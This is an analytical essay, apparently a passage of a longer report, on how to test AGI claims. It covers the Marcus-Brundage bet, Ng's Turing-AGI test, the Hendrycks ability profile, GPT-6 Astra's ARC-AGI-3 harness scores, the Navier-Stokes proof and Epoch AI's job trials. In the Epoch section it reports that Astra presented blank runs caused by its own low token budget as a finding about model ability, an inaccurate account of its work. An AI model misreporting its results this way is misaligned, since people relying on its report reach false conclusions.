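A First Proof score is therefore best read as a minimum for what a developer's systems can do. ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 5 refutes the claim that AI can't produce original mathematics without human help. But a low score wouldn't disprove a company's claim to have an unreleased AGI. To test that claim fairly, outsiders would need to run the unreleased system on sealed problems, and the company would have to let them publish the result even if it was embarrassing. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027.

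## The Marcus–Brundage tasks and the Turing-AGI Test: how good the output must be

First Proof tests only mathematics. Other people have tried to write down a test of AGI itself before any system could pass it, so that nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the results. Their tests differ widely in how good the output must be. One includes writing Pulitzer-calibre books, while another requires a few days of competent work in a job such as answering calls.

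### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, expects fast progress. If AI systems can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of the "general" in AGI.

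At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). The real stakes are lower, because both have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, and the winner only decides where all $22,000 goes. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance.

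The tasks come from lists that Marcus proposed in 2023 and 2024, minus those that needed a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage describe four as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't label the tasks individually, but the list seems to run in that order.

No judge has ruled on any task yet, so the table's last column is an estimate from published evidence. Some of that evidence comes from *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, where Marcus (2026) wrote in September that machines still struggle not to make things up and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels.

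| Task | Level | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes, twists and motives, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary | Uncertain; GPT-5 had a poor visual memory in 2025 |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary | Probably met; GPT-5 already had full marks for reading |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary | Uncertain, given Marcus's complaint about invention |
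| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary | Close; GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on ARC Prize's games, but those are small puzzles |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Probably feasible with software that looks up every case |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Uncertain; models do long programming jobs, but "bug-free" is strict |
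| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement | Elite | Not met, in Marcus's view |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition | Elite | No known example |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition | Elite | Arguable, given OpenAI's mathematics |
| 10. Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Elite | Probably close, given the many Lean proofs of 2026 |

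A system that fails both literary tasks has to pass all the other eight. The bet could therefore depend on whether the judges accept a mathematical result, such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, as a "scientific" discovery that shifted a paradigm. Task 10 is also stricter than it looks, because a footnote suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas and requiring it to succeed on all of them. A system that succeeds on 97% of papers would pass only 54% of the time.

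A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on a wiki page called *Miles Brundage*, complained that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. It imagined AI making a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite writing a Pulitzer-quality book, after which Marcus could claim victory over the optimists. The threshold does allow for that failure, since Brundage can lose tasks 7 and 8 and still win. But if a system did everything up to expert level, it would succeed at only six tasks and Brundage would lose, though that result wouldn't be good evidence that AI had been mostly hype.

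The terms are more generous about how a system gets its results. They cover what is technically feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but they may not build ten completely separate systems. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if they think existing AI could do it.

One reader commented under Marcus and Brundage's post that these rules leave the bet open to cherry-picking, because "you can always get a single fluke". This is a serious problem for the legal briefs. If a system avoided inventing cases on 30% of its tries, it would have an 83% chance of producing at least one clean brief in five tries, but most of its clients would still get invented cases. The objection is weaker for tasks 2, 6 and 10, which explicitly require reliability. It also matters less for books,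 because a jury picks a Pulitzer winner as the best of a year's books, and no novelist writes one every time.

Another reader suggested judging the books and screenplays by mixing machine-written works with prize-winning human ones and asking people which are which. Hiding the authorship is sensible, but it would be better to ask the judges which works deserve the prize. People couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, even though it wasn't good enough to win a Pulitzer.

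### Several days at the office

The Turing-AGI Test, which the computer scientist and online teacher Andrew Ng proposes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), asks for much more ordinary work. In the original Turing Test, a machine passes if a judge who chats with it by text can't distinguish it from a person. Ng points out that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges when the Loebner Prize competition ran that test, and he would rather measure useful work.

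In the Turing-AGI Test, the subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of tasks and doesn't reveal them beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

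The test therefore compares the system with a person doing the same job under the same conditions, which is an easier standard to apply than "Pulitzer-calibre". The training and feedback let the test measure learning as well as existing skill, because the system has to remember on Wednesday what its supervisor said on Monday.

Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must pass, who appoints the judge, or how skilled the skilled human must be. The number of jobs matters most, because one successful week in a call centre is evidence only about call-centre work. A reader on the forum of Ng's education company asked in *The Batch* whether any test that humans design can be novel enough to avoid known patterns. Probably no test can, but human workers rely on known patterns too. A test of ordinary work needs tasks that the developer didn't specifically prepare for, which is a much weaker requirement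 than complete novelty.

### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead measure the mental abilities that the work requires. They define an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical analysis of human test scores. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and 100% signifies AGI.

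| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add to a list of numbers and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
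| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's 57% dates from October 2025 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. No later model appears to have an official score. The project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scores, still listed only these two in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might affect human thinking, still used the same 2025 figures.

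Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). In a later note on the article, he said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

The profile limits how much one outstanding ability can contribute. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved famous theorems could not score higher in that category, and it would still have to remember yesterday's conversation to earn points for memory.

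The total can still hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would in effect give it amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter measure for the same reason.

A simple alternative to the average is the geometric mean:

geometric mean = (score 1 × score 2 × … × score 10)^(1/10)

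A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so GPT-5 gets 0% by this formula. If its memory score rose from zero to one point out of ten, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%. That jump is too large for such a small improvement. No single number describes such an uneven system well, and reporting the ten scores separately avoids the problem.

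Separate scores can also help locate a weakness. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text instead of pictures. The models probably had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them, and a total score would not show that.

A system can sometimes use one ability to hide a weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model without long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations before answering each question. They consider this inefficient and unlikely to work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But if the question is whether a system can do a job, a workaround that succeeds is acceptable. In Ng's test, a system that got through several days of training and feedback by keeping notes would pass.

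The profile also has weaknesses. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A system might answer every question in the battery but fail to notice, halfway through a project, that it should ask for information. Aguilera Briones also points out that the theory has a long history in psychology, but the choice of AI tests and weights is discretionary. Because the categories are weighted equally, the one that includes reaction speed and pointer control counts as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and that different graders may reach different scores.

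### Too hard for people, or too easy to train for?

Several readers thought Marcus and Brundage had asked for too much. One wrote that tasks 7, 8 and 9 would show substantially more than AGI because they were "verging on 'super' intelligence".

This objection is right about the list as a whole. A capable lawyer could follow the film and the novel, write the brief, and perhaps learn the video game and write a decent obituary. That is five successes at most, yet lawyers clearly have general intelligence. If nearly every human would fail a test, an AI system's failure can't show that it falls short of human generality. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open the possibility of an AGI that manages just five.

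Even the profile, which aims at ordinary human level, is harder than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree. Their sample questions cover the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and many well-educated adults would miss at least one of those.

But the objection goes too far if it means that any elite output is superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that word for AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Another reader of the bet mentioned AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024, but it can't write a legal brief. The bet's rule against using ten separate systems does more to ensure generality than the word "Nobel" does.

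A task's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. *hurtling through 2026*, a blogger's mid-year review of predictions, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The blogger also asked whether an AI could make a first-rate text adventure game with ten hours of play from a one-paragraph prompt. According to two AI models, this had pretty clearly not happened yet.

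The argument against ordinary tasks is that developers can train for them. Ng says that AI teams at least indirectly tune their models to published test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies sometimes train on questions very similar or identical to those in a test, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones. A company with millions of recorded calls might build an excellent call-centre system that could do nothing else, and that system's success would do little to support a claim of AGI.

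Training a system for a specific task weakens a claim of AGI under ARC Prize's definition, but not under OpenAI's if the trained system does most kinds of valuable work. Either way, a fair test can't forbid training altogether. Marcus and Brundage permit some tailoring because no human writes an Oscar-calibre screenplay without having seen a film.

Ng's test keeps the task secret, but this helps only if the judge draws on enough jobs. Suppose there are 100 kinds of computer-based job, and a company has trained its system to do only 80 of them. If the judge picks one job at random, the system has an 80% chance of passing. If it must pass ten different jobs, its chance falls to about 10%. Raising the required standard from competent to brilliant would not have the same effect, because the company could train the system further on the same 80 jobs.

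The two objections concern separate choices. The level of output should match the human level named in the claim, and the range of tasks should be wide enough that a developer can't prepare for each one. Elite tasks are a reasonable test of a claim of superhuman ability. For a claim of ordinary human-level AGI, many undisclosed jobs at a professional standard would be a better test than a few masterpieces.

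Both sides also accuse each other of changing the standard for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria keep shifting as AI masters tasks once thought to require human intellect. Ng complains that businesses set a much lower standard to justify their promises of imminent AGI. Predicted dates shift too. Marcus quotes Elon Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and Musk's prediction in August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars each time and got no response. He had already made a public offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), which challenged Musk's optimism about AGI.

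Revising a test is legitimate when a narrow program has passed it, as happened with chess, but less defensible when the critic had agreed in advance that passing would be enough. Marcus has committed himself in writing to two standards, his bet with Brundage and *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-authored. A system could score 100% under that definition without writing a prize-worthy book or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage might then still lose the bet, but Marcus could hardly cite the lack of such work as proof that the system wasn't an AGI.

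## GPT-6 Astra and the announcement of an "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Unlike Marcus and Brundage, who wrote down what would settle their bet, Brockman and Huang gave no definition of AGI or threshold for it, so anyone who wants to test their claims has to supply both.

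### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman hedged a good deal. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level concept. His comments before the launch were closer to a forecast about a period than a claim about a system. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

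Sam Altman had been even less enthusiastic on a podcast before the briefing. Information Age quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

Huang said without qualification that AGI had arrived. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's evidence was that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. An earlier version of the post, which he deleted, had said 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Neither number measures what Astra can do. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and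 again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, which doesn't make Huang wrong but is a reason to give his word little weight as evidence.

TNW writes that Brockman was using one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". But the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, found no definition in either man's statement, and Brockman offers none in the Stratechery interview. The phrase is also too vague to help much. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

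### The evidence at the launch

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents demonstrations and benchmark scores but never calls the model AGI. In one video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. This is a much better demonstration than Nigel's, because no short program could do all of it. But OpenAI chose the tasks and says in a footnote that the clips are edited excerpts.

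Astra's benchmark results, which come closer to representative outputs, were uneven. It scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, it scored 61.2, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic importance. That result is awkward for a claim of AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

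The most striking improvement was on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's table shows 7.8% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra. Brockman wrote on X that the benchmark was "now saturated", meaning that scores had almost no room to rise.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must press things to find out what they do, work out the goal, and then plan how to reach it. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark earlier in 2026, every frontier model scored under 1%. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports a score of 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

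ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. It paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 40, no matter how many others gave up. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, who is probably somewhat better than a typical person.

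The benchmark's score compares a player's actions with this baseline, so people don't automatically get 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually solved a game. Astra kept terse notes as it played, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists, in order, changes to make to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

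### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table shows the cost of each run and the scores on games that ARC Prize has not published.

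| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

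The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings because each is the best result in its column. OpenAI's launch tables likewise give the maximum score at any setting. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the run at maximum reasoning. OpenAI presumably switched to the highest figure before publishing. The choice of setting hardly matters in this case, since the Provider Adapter scores span only 3.2 points.

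In the Standard harness they span 45 points. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because, with private reasoning off, it did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. More reasoning usually made the runs cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

All of the runs were expensive compared with people. ARC Prize's human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the money spent on the $18,817 run would have covered around 1,470 human attempts.

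### Why the harness mattered so much

OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it investigated Sol's poor scores. ARC Prize's official harness discarded all of Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, and Sol lost its early discoveries about how the game worked.

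A person would struggle too if they had to play an unfamiliar game, forgot all their thoughts after every move, and were left with only a list of moves and a few brief notes.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published these figures for both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

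The same explanation fits Astra's two scores. On games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

### Which question each score answers

ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms. A harness that a company builds around its own model could help solve the games, so a difference in scores might reflect that engineering. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so a test without that feature measures a system that hardly anyone uses.

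Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. The Standard score compares models on the same bare interface, while the Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

The 99.9% seems the better figure for judging an AGI claim, because a failure caused by the harness is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. The human testers also remembered their own thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter makes Astra's test conditions more like theirs. Even the 62.7% is above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, though that estimate may not apply exactly to the unpublished games.

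TNW's headline therefore goes too far in crediting the 99.9% to the harness and not the model. Much the same settings took Sol to only 38.3% on the public games, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from Astra itself. But TNW is right to object to OpenAI's table, which compares Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the official harness. OpenAI mentioned Astra's harness in a footnote, but only five weeks earlier it had argued that the official harness badly understated what Sol could do. With the official harness for both, Astra's 62.7% is still about eight times Sol's 7.8%.

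Harnesses can also do more than restore a model's memory. ARC Prize tried Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so a near-perfect result on these games isn't unique to Astra.

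### Why a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of changing the standard after Astra passed. ARC Prize's Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In the benchmark's games, pressing a button in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal. Office work is less tidy, since customers change their minds and it is often unclear when a task is finished.

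The score shows that Astra needed less experience than people to learn these games, so a sceptic can no longer object, as they could before September, that AI systems need much more experience than people to learn a new game. To refute an AGI claim under ARC Prize's definition, a critic now has to find some other skill that people acquire more easily.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at." He may be right, but he didn't give an example.

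The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) looked for evidence beyond ARC-AGI-3 by assessing Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. The other tests include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably and so comes closest to OpenAI's charter.

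The Society reports that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities these tests cover. A missing result doesn't mean Astra would fail, and a newer model would probably do at least as well at conversation as the older ones did. But people who say a system has general ability need evidence from a wide range of tasks, and in September much of that evidence didn't exist.

### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

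On 8 September, five days after the launch, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The proof shows that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, at which point the equations of fluid flow break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that, if the proof held up, it would be the most important by an AI model to date by a significant margin.

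Astra didn't find the proof, though the proof came so soon after Brockman's remarks that it looked like excellent evidence for the AGI claim about Astra. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model that was still in training and was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Astra later spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it, which is hard and useful work but much less than solving the problem.

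The internal model had help from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others that they don't. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the famous problems and moved agents from the others to it. Partway through, they also replaced the model with a further-trained version. They used Codex to pass the best ideas from group to group. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began.

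The proof is therefore the best output of a very large system that included people making strategic decisions, and customers who paid for Astra in September did not get anything comparable. Solving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for Astra's output. Nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run.

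Other mathematicians may deserve some of the credit. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour about work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been putting their drafts into Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

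The AGI Society is right to conclude about Astra that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. Otherwise a company could claim generality by combining one model's mathematics with a second model's coding and a third's conversation, even if none of the three is general. A company may reasonably count several models working together as one system, but then it has to test that combination on everything. The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence for Brockman's personal belief that OpenAI had reached AGI than for Huang's claim about Astra, because a claim about the company can draw on its unreleased models.

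The name "Astra" can cause the same confusion because it covers several versions, and a score for one doesn't apply to the others. An internal version produced the ten mathematical results of August. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

### Replies from Marcus and other critics

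Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." The charge of "no evidence" is slightly unfair, since the model Huang was talking about had a page of published scores, but Huang didn't connect any of them to a definition.

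Forrester, a research firm, accused Marcus in turn of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write *A Definition of AGI* but now brought up his ten tasks with Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable, since a score for Astra on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* would have been a more relevant reply to Huang than pointing out that it hadn't written an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

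Johnson said she did not believe Astra was AGI, because AGI has no stable definition. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument supports leaving the question open. Huxiu makes a similar mistake in arguing that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it hasn't. People who use different definitions can keep disagreeing however capable a system becomes.

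Marcus' more considered view was milder. *On Progress Toward AGI*, an online forum discussion, reproduces a "hot take" in which he called Astra's success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of AGI. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. He most wanted to know how robust its abilities were.

According to Huxiu's article, Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer who wants a "highly autonomous" worker would have to plan around the 70 minutes, and even then one job in five would fail.

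## Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work

The most direct evidence on whether a current model could hold down a job comes from Epoch AI, which gave models the kind of work its own employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, reports the results for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

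### Tasks and marking

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI on his own job. His idea, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, was to pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and keep checking as the models improve. AI failed all of the tasks he tried.

Epoch then expanded the experiment. In an October round, six earlier models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model received roughly the context a new hire would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, so nobody could pick out its best answer.

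Epoch marks the work by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the percentage of rubric items that the output meets. The rubric contains the same items on which Epoch would judge an employee. At 100%, Epoch could safely automate the task. The top average in October was 65%, and Epoch would reject a person's work at that score or ask for revisions.

### An average of 82% and no passes

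Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared that top score in October. In the November study, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 82%. Yet the two newer models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so the index would have been little help in choosing between them for this work.

The tied models may have different strengths that their tie doesn't show. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the September version of Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Epoch's staff build data tools fairly often and presumably prove few theorems.

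An average of 82% sounds close to a pass, but it can be a long way off. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items and a model meets each one with probability 0.82, independently of the others. Then

probability of meeting all 20 items = 0.82^20 = 1.9%

To pass half the time, the model would need a probability of about 97% on each item. Real rubric items aren't independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Still, the example shows how a model's average could rise for some time before it passed any tasks, and then it might start passing many within a few months.

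The best result was in data centre research, where two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. That is below Epoch's standard for employees, but companies pay for work of that quality.

### What went wrong in Astra's pilot experiment

One of the October tasks was to run a pilot experiment on some language models. GPT-6 Astra did much of the work but still failed. The researcher has to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. Hong and colleagues report that Astra set the budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer.

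Researchers run pilot experiments partly to catch ordinary mistakes like that one. But Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose the models were right 80% of the time when they finished. With 22% of runs blank, they would appear to be right only 62% of the time (0.78 × 0.80). If the hard questions needed the most text, most of the blanks would fall on those, and the models would seem unable to answer hard questions when they had only reached the output limit. Astra had mistaken poor elicitation for a lack of ability. Human researchers make that mistake too, but a careful one would have looked at a few blank runs and tried again with a higher limit.

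Astra could still have earned marks for working code and a tidy analysis. But someone who relied on its report would have reached a false conclusion, so the share of rubric items it met may overstate how useful the report was.

In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

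Hong found related faults in the newer models. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That last fault makes the others harder to fix, because drawing ten charts and choosing one helps little if the model can't tell which is best.

### METR's 27 hours

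Three days after Epoch published its November results, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, released figures that seem much more favourable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person more than three working days, though the model may finish much sooner.

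*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR's researchers, introduced the measure. They timed people on a range of tasks, ran models on the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, whatever the value of b.

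The 50% horizon is a sensible measure for comparing models because tests can estimate it fairly well. A 99% horizon would depend on a few rare failures, some of them probably caused by faulty tasks. But the 50% horizon leaves out b, which an employer would want to know.

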